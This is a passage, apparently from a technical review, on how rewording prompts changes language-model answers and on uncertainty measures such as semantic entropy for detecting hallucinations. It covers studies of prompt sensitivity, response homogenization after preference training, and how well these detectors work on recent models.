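where p₀ is the probability before training, r is the predicted score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the river and thief metaphors start out equally likely, the river scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The river becomes exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely as the thief, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. A slight preference for the typical answer can remove most of the variety. If the same typical answer suits several prompts, those prompts will often share it.

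Jiang and colleagues found a weakness in reward models that could have this effect. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. Agreement was markedly lower among responses that people rated about equally good. They argue that training on such scores makes a model overvalue one of several good answers, but they did not test this by training a model. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Robert Kirk and colleagues that training on human preferences reduces the variety of outputs, compared with training on example responses alone. That supports the link between preference training and repetition, but whether such training also makes different prompts share responses is a separate question, as the river and thief example showed.

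Safety training can cause merging more directly. Developers train models to decline many kinds of harmful request. If a model declines with a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that", requests for a bomb recipe and a stolen password get the same text. The refusal may also change very little when the prompt is reworded. A measure of uncertainty based on variation would then be low, even though the response contains no factual answer, so experiments on factual accuracy should count refusals separately.

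### Where the prompts merge

Two prompts that get the same text could become identical inside the model, or they could stay different until the software picks the words. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different internal states rules out the first possibility for standard models. It has four steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final internal states is a smooth function of the model's parameters, of a kind that mathematicians call real-analytic.
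2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice of parameters has no chance of landing in it.
3. For any two different prompts, one can construct parameters that give them different states, so the function is not zero everywhere.
4. Developers start training from random parameters, which therefore miss the thin set. The usual training steps can bend and stretch the space of parameters, but they cannot squeeze a region with volume into that set.

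Measurements agree with the theorem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between the states of any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Their threshold for counting two states as identical was 0.000001. They also ran a harsher test on two smaller models, adding every possible token to the ten prompts whose states were closest together. No two states coincided among the more than 343 billion pairs this produced for each model.

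Heavy rounding can give different prompts the same internal state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such matches at full precision or with internal states rounded to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, it reports some, mostly in the deeper layers.

In a model that computes without rounding, different prompts can give exactly the same result once the software picks one token and discards the probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens, so a single token carries at most 17 bits of information about the prompt. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.51 after one prompt and 0.99 after another, the model outputs "Paris" for both at a temperature of zero.

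*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) gives a simpler case. If "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat", then without random sampling, the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same complete text. Once the software adds "sat" to the shorter prompt, the model has the same input in both cases, so the rest of the text is the same. Most pairs of prompts never become identical, because the original prompt remains part of the input. A longer response therefore has more places where the difference between the prompts can show.

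The theorem establishes that two prompts' states are not identical before the last step, but not how much they have converged. The states of two paraphrases could differ in ways that barely affect the next word, in which case most of the merging that matters would already have happened inside the model. The states can also remain quite different until the last step. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work showing that machine-made prompts often take different paths through a model's layers than comparable natural text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an input generated to match a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all.

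A reader who sees one "Paris" response cannot tell whether the model assigned it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 can usually reveal the difference. The chance of getting "Paris" ten times in a row is about one in 800 if the probability is 0.51, and about 90% if it is 0.99.

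## How far a small change of wording moves the response

A "Paris" that had a probability of 0.51 can become another answer after a slight rewording, while a "Paris" at 0.99 is hard to dislodge. Suppose a model has only two candidate answers, and let g be the gap between their raw scores, which researchers call logits. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the leading answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

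With a gap of 0.2, the leading answer has a probability of 0.55. If a rewording shifts the gap by 0.4 in favour of the other answer, the gap becomes −0.2 and the probability falls to 0.45, so the other answer becomes more likely. With a gap of 4, the same shift only lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97.

Rewordings shift the gap by different amounts, in either direction. The last column of this table assumes the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.4.

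| Gap | Probability of the leading answer | Probability after a shift of 0.4 against it | Rewordings that change the most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | practically none |

This accounts for both the stability and the sudden changes. At a temperature of zero, every prompt with a gap above zero gets the same answer, however much the prompts differ, so a rewording that keeps the gap above zero has no visible effect. When the gap is close to zero, a trivial rewording can change the answer. This is true whether or not the answer is correct, so a wrong answer with a gap of 4 stays the same under nearly every rewording.

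The changes look more sudden at a temperature of zero, which switches off random sampling. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of one of two possible answers from 0.55 to 0.45. At a temperature of zero, the answer changes every time. At a temperature of 1, two responses to the original prompt already differ 49.5% of the time, and a response to the original differs from a response to the rewording 50.5% of the time, an increase of only one percentage point. Many of the experiments below use a temperature of zero.

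A model chooses each token of a response based on the tokens before it. Suppose it is nearly undecided between "Yes" and "No" when someone asks whether 91 is prime. If it starts with "No", it will probably go on to say that 91 equals 7 times 13, but if it starts with "Yes", it will probably argue that 91 has no divisors other than 1 and itself. So a small shift in the gap between two early candidates can change the whole response. Long responses also have more places to diverge. If a rewording had a 1% chance of changing the top token at each step, a response of 200 tokens would stay identical only 13% of the time. Most of those changes would affect only the phrasing, and a model can work through a sum differently and still get the same total, so the text changes much more often than the answer.

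### Measurements inside the model

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far a model's last internal state can move before its next-token probabilities change by more than a set tolerance. In the formula for two candidate tokens, this distance is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either token, so the state behind a probability of 0.98 can move about 13 times as far as the state behind 0.55. In 360 cases where the model was confident, the distance tended to rise with the gap between the top two logits (a correlation of 0.62).

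Across 309 more varied prompts, however, that correlation was −0.40, probably because the measure tracks the absolute change in probabilities. When a model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, no single probability can move far, even if the top token changes easily. So one token must be clearly the most probable for the measure to be a good guide to whether the answer will hold.

Liu and Chu measured how far a paraphrase moves a model's internal state by tracking pairs of prompts with the same meaning through the layers of Llama3.2-3B, a small open model. The distance between the two states grew from near zero to about 70. In an image classifier they used for comparison, the states for pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Vectors in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so part of the growth in distance may be due to scale.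 But when Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which suggests that the distance does matter. Typing errors moved the states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and swapping words for synonyms moved them least.

Liu and Chu also report that the template around a multiple-choice question usually explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. This need not affect the answers. For example, a template that adds 3 to the logit of every option leaves the gaps between options unchanged.

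### Early reports and the scoring problem

The first studies of prompt sensitivity reported very large effects. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting alone could shift accuracy by up to 76 points, according to *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Two papers from 2024, POSIX and ProSA, proposed scores for comparing models' sensitivity. ProSA also found that models were less sensitive when they were more confident, as one would expect if near-ties between possible answers cause the changes.

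Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each and a temperature of zero. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question.

They then marked the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option with the highest probability, regardless of what the model would have written. This can go wrong if a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is". The first word is then unlikely to be any of the options, and the order of their small probabilities may have little to do with the answer the model would go on to give. In the other method, a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the correct answer and the response,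 and classified the response as right or wrong.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, its average accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. Guessing among four options would score 0.25, so most of the variation under rigid scoring must have come from the scoring method.

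The rankings of models also became steadier on some benchmarks. Among the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model judge wasn't needed on the MATH benchmark, where the marking software could recognise equivalent expressions and rankings were equally stable under both methods. Judges also add some variation of their own. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

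A small standard deviation in accuracy across templates is weak evidence that individual answers are stable. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, the template has no effect on 900 answers, but each of the other 100 is independently right or wrong with equal probability. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼) = 5, or 0.005 as a share of the test. Gemma-2's standard deviation is also 0.005, a figure that could occur even if one in ten answers were arbitrary.

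For each benchmark in Hua and colleagues' study, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. This table shows how often the answers to a single question were all correct or all incorrect.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
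| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures to show that templates hardly matter. But at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions, and for nearly half of those on GPQA. The 14% on ARC-Challenge is close to the share of arbitrary answers in the coin-toss example.

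The real share of answers that change is probably higher, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. A model that gave 12 different birth years, all wrong, would score as perfectly consistent. This probably inflates GPT-4.1-mini's consistency score on SimpleQA, where Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy at 15.7% in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

### Prompt multiplicity

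Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, compare the answers themselves instead of whether they are right. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different versions of a prompt give similar accuracy overall but different answers to individual questions. They measure it in two ways:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.
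- **Self-consistency** is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer to a given question.

Suppose a model answers a question under ten versions of the prompt, choosing one option nine times and another once. The question's self-consistency, the probability that two independently drawn versions produce the same answer, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the split is eight to two, it is 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-sensitive when its self-consistency is below 0.8, so only the second split qualifies. Ambiguity is stricter, since it counts a question if even one answer differs. It can also only rise as researchers add versions of the prompt, which makes it hard to compare between studies.

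They tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat had an accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 points across versions of the prompt. Yet its ambiguity was 60.5%, so it changed its answer to most of the questions. Four of the other five models in the paper's main results had an ambiguity of 50% or more. The exception was Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had almost the same accuracy as Llama2-13B-Chat but an ambiguity of 31%.

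These figures, however, come from reordering parts of the prompt rather than rewording it. For Med-HALT, the researchers shuffled the answer options, and for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, they shuffled the worked examples that came before the question. Of the three benchmarks they focus on, only Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the factually correct continuation of a text, involved paraphrasing. Ambiguity there was roughly 40%, but nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases kept their meaning.

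The scoring is also close to the kind that Hua and colleagues blame. Ganesh and colleagues took the option with the lowest perplexity, which depends on the average log probability of its n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

A model might write something else if it could answer freely, but the scoring problem seen on ARC-Challenge cannot fully explain the high ambiguity on Med-HALT. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy swung by tens of points because some templates didn't suit the rigid scoring method, whereas on Med-HALT it barely moved. A more likely reason for the ambiguity is that these models, several from 2023 or earlier, were close to guessing on hard medical questions and so had many near-ties.

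### Free-form answers to checked paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues avoid most of these problems. They let models answer freely, varied the question itself, and compared the results question by question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and any that failed a check by a language model or a test of two-way entailment. They ran 13 models at a temperature of zero. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest, were:

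| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

A conflict in the last column means that at least two wordings of a question got different marks. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, an answer could be marked correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so some conflicts are between answering and declining to answer. Average accuracy on SimpleQA changed by less than a point, even though almost a third of the questions had conflicting marks. The highest conflict rate for any model was 47.6%, for the smallest version of Qwen 3 on GSM8K. Two different wrong answers count as agreement in these figures, as they do in those of Hua and colleagues.

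Imperfect paraphrases probably account for some of the conflicts. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that 92–98% of them asked exactly the same thing. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That is more than GPT-4.1's 15.1% on GSM8K, although a faulty paraphrase will not always change the answer. All 13 models also lost between 3 and 7 points of average accuracy on GSM8K, which a shared set of bad paraphrases could cause. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check did not change their conclusions. Faulty paraphrases are also less likely to explain a rate as high as the 29.7% on SimpleQA.

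Larger models were generally more consistent. Among the Qwen 3 models, the rate of conflicting results on TruthfulQA fell from 41% for the smallest to 26% for the largest. On SimpleQA, however, the rate rose from 8% to 35%, apparently because the smallest model got every question wrong in its original wording and had few correct answers that could conflict with the wrong ones. Reasoning at length before answering also improved consistency but did not remove the conflicts.

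For most questions, but not all, small changes to a prompt bring only modest changes in the output. GPT-4.1 got the same mark under every wording for 70–92% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Near-ties between possible answers would explain how the paraphrase generator that Yu and colleagues trained could overturn some of GPT-5's correct answers.

### Newer models

Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026 show a similar pattern with smaller effects, although none of them repeats that experiment exactly.

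Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tried three kinds of paraphrase and recorded the loss of accuracy from the most damaging one, which averaged 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5. Typing errors and other damage to individual words lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

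They also estimate how much of the variation in correctness comes from the form of the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part comes from questions that a model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. It made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so this part also includes any random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit.

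A high within-question share of the variation doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its within-question share is 20%. A better model that always gets 95 right and gets the other 5 right half the time has a share of 51%, because its accuracy varies much less from question to question.

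In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues drew 20 responses to each question alone and 20 with thousands of made-up words in front of it, all at a temperature of 1. For each question, they calculated how much the share of correct responses changed, ignoring the direction. They then averaged these changes and subtracted the amount that chance alone would produce.

When irrelevant text was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, while the average change per question was between 1.4 and 4.9 points. Most of the change came from a minority of questions. On GPQA, the 10% of questions with the largest drops in accuracy lost an average of 12 points with GPT-5.5 and 53 points with Mistral Large 3. Irrelevant text is not a paraphrase, so these numbers don't measure the effect of rewording. They do show that, in 2026 models,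 overall accuracy can stay steady while accuracy on individual questions changes, even after a correction for chance.

The results also fit the near-tie account. Rewording tended to have a larger effect on questions where the model was already uncertain, though not in a predictable direction. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was a modest 0.21 when the two were measured on separate samples. The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, the average correlation between models was zero, so badly written questions are unlikely to be the cause. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, the average change on that benchmark fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

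The result is similar for average scores on opinion questions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports paraphrasing all 18 items of a questionnaire and giving both versions to eight current models, ten times each. The models' average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. Averaging over items and repeats would hide many changes to single answers, just as overall accuracy does.

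### Random errors and persistent errors

A wrong answer that changes with the prompt needs a different remedy from one that doesn't. Ganesh and colleagues asked Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct how to treat a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Both chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, so an ordinary benchmark would record the same mistake for both. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time.

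They call the first kind of error randomness and the second, the persistent error described earlier, a prompt-agnostic error. They also count a correct answer as randomness if it depends on the version of the prompt, since the model could easily have got it wrong. By this standard, the models gave fewer reliably correct answers than their accuracy suggests. Accuracy on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT was mostly between 20% and 35%, but most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, probably because its questions target myths that are common in training data. Many more of the errors on Med-HALT were random.

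A measure of uncertainty can flag random errors, but persistent ones need an outside source of facts. One common method is to search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. When Ganesh and colleagues did this with Wikipedia, the models made fewer errors overall, but some of the persistent errors became random. The search matched documents by their words, so paraphrases of a question could retrieve different documents, which is another way a small change of wording can have a large effect.

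The distinction between consistency and correctness also limits methods for detecting false answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detectors, including perplexity, entropy and a method that compares a model's answers with one another. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores separately over correct and incorrect answers, and tested whether the two averages differed systematically. They repeated the test for answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed. Testing four detectors on three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind. At p < 0.05, the scores differed between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6.

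On Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT, three of the four detectors also separated correct answers from incorrect ones, so Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that these techniques "detect consistency, not correctness" is too strong for those two benchmarks. None of the four did so on TruthfulQA, as one would expect where most errors are persistent. The tests compare only average scores, so they don't show how many individual wrong answers each detector would catch.

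## Measuring uncertainty from the spread of responses

The detectors that Ganesh and colleagues tested tracked consistency more reliably than correctness. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known measure of consistency. It estimates H(Y|x), the forward entropy at a single prompt, over meanings instead of strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised the method and tested it on more models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

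### Semantic entropy step by step

The calculation for one question has three steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1. They also drew one at 0.1, which they treated as the model's answer and marked right or wrong.
2. Group the responses by meaning. Compare each response with the first member of every existing group, and add it to a group if the two entail each other in the context of the question. A response that matches no group starts a new one.
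3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the log probability per token, though they concede that the correction has "little theoretical justification". A simpler version of their measure ignores the probabilities and uses the share of responses in each group. This version performed about as well in their tests and works with services that return only text.

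Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra while three mean Sydney. The simpler version gives

H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

Seven answers for Sydney and three for Canberra would also give 0.88 bits. Ten different answers would give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Ten matching answers would give 0 bits, whether they all mean Canberra or all mean Sydney.

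Farquhar and colleagues ran six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. The researchers left out the source passages that came with some questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study.

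"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" presents a method meant to detect only confabulations, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. According to the paper, the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

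Grouping by strict entailment can also cause false alarms. In one example, a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in one response and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups, which raised the entropy, although the answers differed only in precision.

### Graded similarity instead of groups

Some variants of semantic entropy avoid the yes-or-no decision by using the degree of similarity between responses. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) describe several, including kernel language entropy and a measure based on each response's nearest neighbours. They tested one called von Neumann entropy. It puts the similarities between all N responses in a matrix, divides the matrix by N, and applies the entropy formula to the resulting eigenvalues, which sum to 1.

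For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 bits for identical responses and 1 bit for unrelated ones. A similarity of 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, and an entropy of 0.29 bits. A rule that groups responses with a similarity above 0.85 would put these two in one group and give an entropy of 0 bits.

Other variants try to account for meanings that the sample missed. The Good–Turing correction estimates the total number of meanings as

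K × N / (N − n₁)

where K is the number of groups and n₁ is the number of groups with only one response. If ten responses form three groups, two of them with a single response, the estimate is 3.75. But if all ten responses match, K is 1 and n₁ is 0, so the estimate stays at 1 and the entropy stays at zero.

### Right and wrong answers with the same score

A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's largest city is right, but it is wrong if it gives the same answer when asked for the capital. If it answers "Sydney" every time, both questions have a semantic entropy of zero, even though they have different meanings. The estimated entropy can be zero even when the model isn't certain. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time.

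AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it is exactly 0.5 on any set of questions where every score is zero.

Ties also limit the AUROC over a full set of questions. Let a be the share of wrong answers with a score of zero. Each of those can at best tie with a right answer, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − a/2

If 60% of a model's wrong answers are to questions where all the sampled responses matched in meaning, semantic entropy cannot achieve an AUROC above 0.7. How much this limit matters depends on how often responses match.

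### How often all the responses match

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten short responses to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1. Grouping the responses by text overlap put all ten in a single group for 40% of the questions, and grouping them by embedding similarity did so for 79%. Liu calls this pattern response homogenization and attributes it to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

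The evidence for this is a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 200 of the questions. All ten responses from the base version, which had learned only to predict text, fell into a single group for 1.0% of the questions. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figure was 28.5%. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Some of the base model's variety may have come from rambling, since nobody had trained it to answer questions, but Liu inspected its responses and describes them as factually meaningful.

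The homogenization rate was far lower for other models, at 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 4.0% for Zephyr, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3. Knowing that a model has had instruction training is therefore not enough to predict whether its responses will all fall into one group.

#### The grouping method matters

The result depends heavily on how the responses are grouped. The text-overlap method merges two responses if they share at least 40% of the pairs of adjacent letters that occur in either. Liu describes this method as the most conservative, but it can merge answers that contradict each other. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" share about 70% of their pairs, so the method would put them in one group.

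Mutual entailment, the test in the original method, put all responses in a single group for only 6–9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for text overlap. In a sample of the single groups formed using embeddings, only 19% of response pairs passed the entailment test. Liu argues that entailment is too strict here, because two responses can give the same answer with different supporting details. This is plausible, but the true rate of single groups remains very uncertain.

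With Mistral-7B, text overlap gave 1.0% on 200 questions, while two embedding models gave 78% and 92% on 50 questions. The numbers of groups the two embedding models found per question had a correlation of only 0.03, so the models hardly agreed on which questions had varied responses. Liu also takes the low correlation as independent confirmation.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Raising a similarity threshold can only split groups, so it should not increase the single-group rate. Yet Liu reports that the rate rose from 28% to 55% when the text-overlap threshold was raised from 0.3 to 0.5. These figures would be consistent if the thresholds were distances instead of similarities. The comparison between the base and instruction-trained models is more informative than any single percentage, because both models were measured with the same procedure.

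Response length also affects the single-group rate. On 50 questions, the rate for Qwen3-14B fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the response limit from 40 tokens to 200. Longer responses can differ more in wording, which lowers text overlap even when the answer is the same. Raising the temperature helped less. In a small test with five responses per question, the rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5.

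#### Which stage of training is responsible

Liu also compared successive versions of two models. Each started as a base model, was trained on example responses, and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Tulu-3's last stage also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

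| Model | Stage | Questions with a single group | Average groups in ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | Example responses | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | Preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu-3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3 | Example responses | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3 | Preference training and checkable tasks | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause of the collapse. The Zephyr figures support this only weakly. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight out of 200, and the average number of groups fell by about as much in the example-response stage as in preference training. For Tulu-3, the last stage produced one such question, and the average number of groups went up. The effect was largest in Qwen3-14B, but its developers have not released the intermediate version that would show which stage caused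 it.

### Token probabilities and internal states

Ten matching responses look the same whether the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 or 0.9999. Token probabilities can show the difference from a single response. Liu prefers token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response.

For the 40% of questions whose responses all fell into one group under text overlap, semantic entropy is always zero and so has an AUROC of 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better, at 0.603, but given one wrong and one right answer, it would rank them in the wrong order about 40% of the time. Imperfect marking may have lowered token entropy's AUROC, since a small language model judged the answers and agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers. On school maths problems, token entropy reached 0.724, but counting the tokens in the response gave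 0.849.

Training also reduces token entropy. In the Zephyr series, it fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 in the final version. Token entropy is also low when a model assigns a probability close to 1 to a false answer.

#### Semantic Energy

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. This conversion discards the logits' overall level, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. Ma and colleagues argue that the level carries information, because models tend to produce higher logits for material like their training data.

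The method groups sampled responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then takes the negative logit of each chosen token, averages these over each response, and adds up the averages within each group. A low total, or "energy", indicates confidence. The table gives AUROCs for two models on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, single-group questions | Wrong answers among single-group questions |
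|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

When all of Qwen3-8B's responses to a Chinese SimpleQA question agreed, they were wrong 44% of the time, so a semantic entropy of zero did not reliably indicate a correct answer. Semantic Energy partly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones on those questions, but its AUROC was at most 0.667.

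The method also has a theoretical weakness, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The usual training objective depends only on probabilities, so it does not directly fix the level of the logits. Any link between that level and the model's knowledge is a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise the model, and may differ between models. Using the method also requires access to logits, which commercial services generally do not provide.

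#### Probes and changes to training

*Semantic entropy probes* are small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes training them on scores calculated from sampled responses. Once trained, a probe needs only one pass through the model, so it takes much less compute than sampling. But a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would also give a persistent error a score of zero.

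Another approach is to change the model so that its responses vary more, as in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026). This would help only if the extra variety appeared mainly on questions the model gets wrong. If it appeared equally on all questions, semantic entropy would rise for both right and wrong answers.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

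Pawar and colleagues tested 13 measures on four models, and the table shows three of those measures for GPT-5.4. The last column, "token variation", comes from their TopK score, which adds the average token entropy to the variance of the average log probability per token across sampled responses. For GPT-5.4, the service returned only one candidate token at each step, so the entropy was zero and only the variance remained.

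| Questions | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | Token variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA (several facts to combine) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
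| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing on four of the seven sets. Depending on the experiment, 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers had all their responses in a single group. The share was highest on the financial summaries. If it was also 99% for GPT-5.4, semantic entropy could not have scored above 0.505 on those summaries.

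Part of this failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped responses by embedding similarity, with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95. Many of the errors were in a date or an amount, such as a date with the right day and month but the wrong year. Such a change may barely alter an embedding, so responses with different years or amounts could end up in one group. The cheque results support this explanation. Von Neumann entropy used the same embeddings without a threshold and scored 0.774, so the responses must have differed in ways that the grouping discarded.

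Token variation did better on most sets, but it also failed often. Among single-group questions with wrong answers, between 21% and 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical question with a right answer, depending on the set. An uninformative score would give 50%. The sets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and on every set the best measure's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other measure's.

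Semantic entropy does better on multiple-choice questions, where responses are easy to group because two responses agree if they pick the same option. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested it on seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, using three multiple-choice benchmarks and ten samples per question. Its average AUROC was 0.741, so repeated samples from reasoning models still differ often enough to be informative, at least on hard questions.

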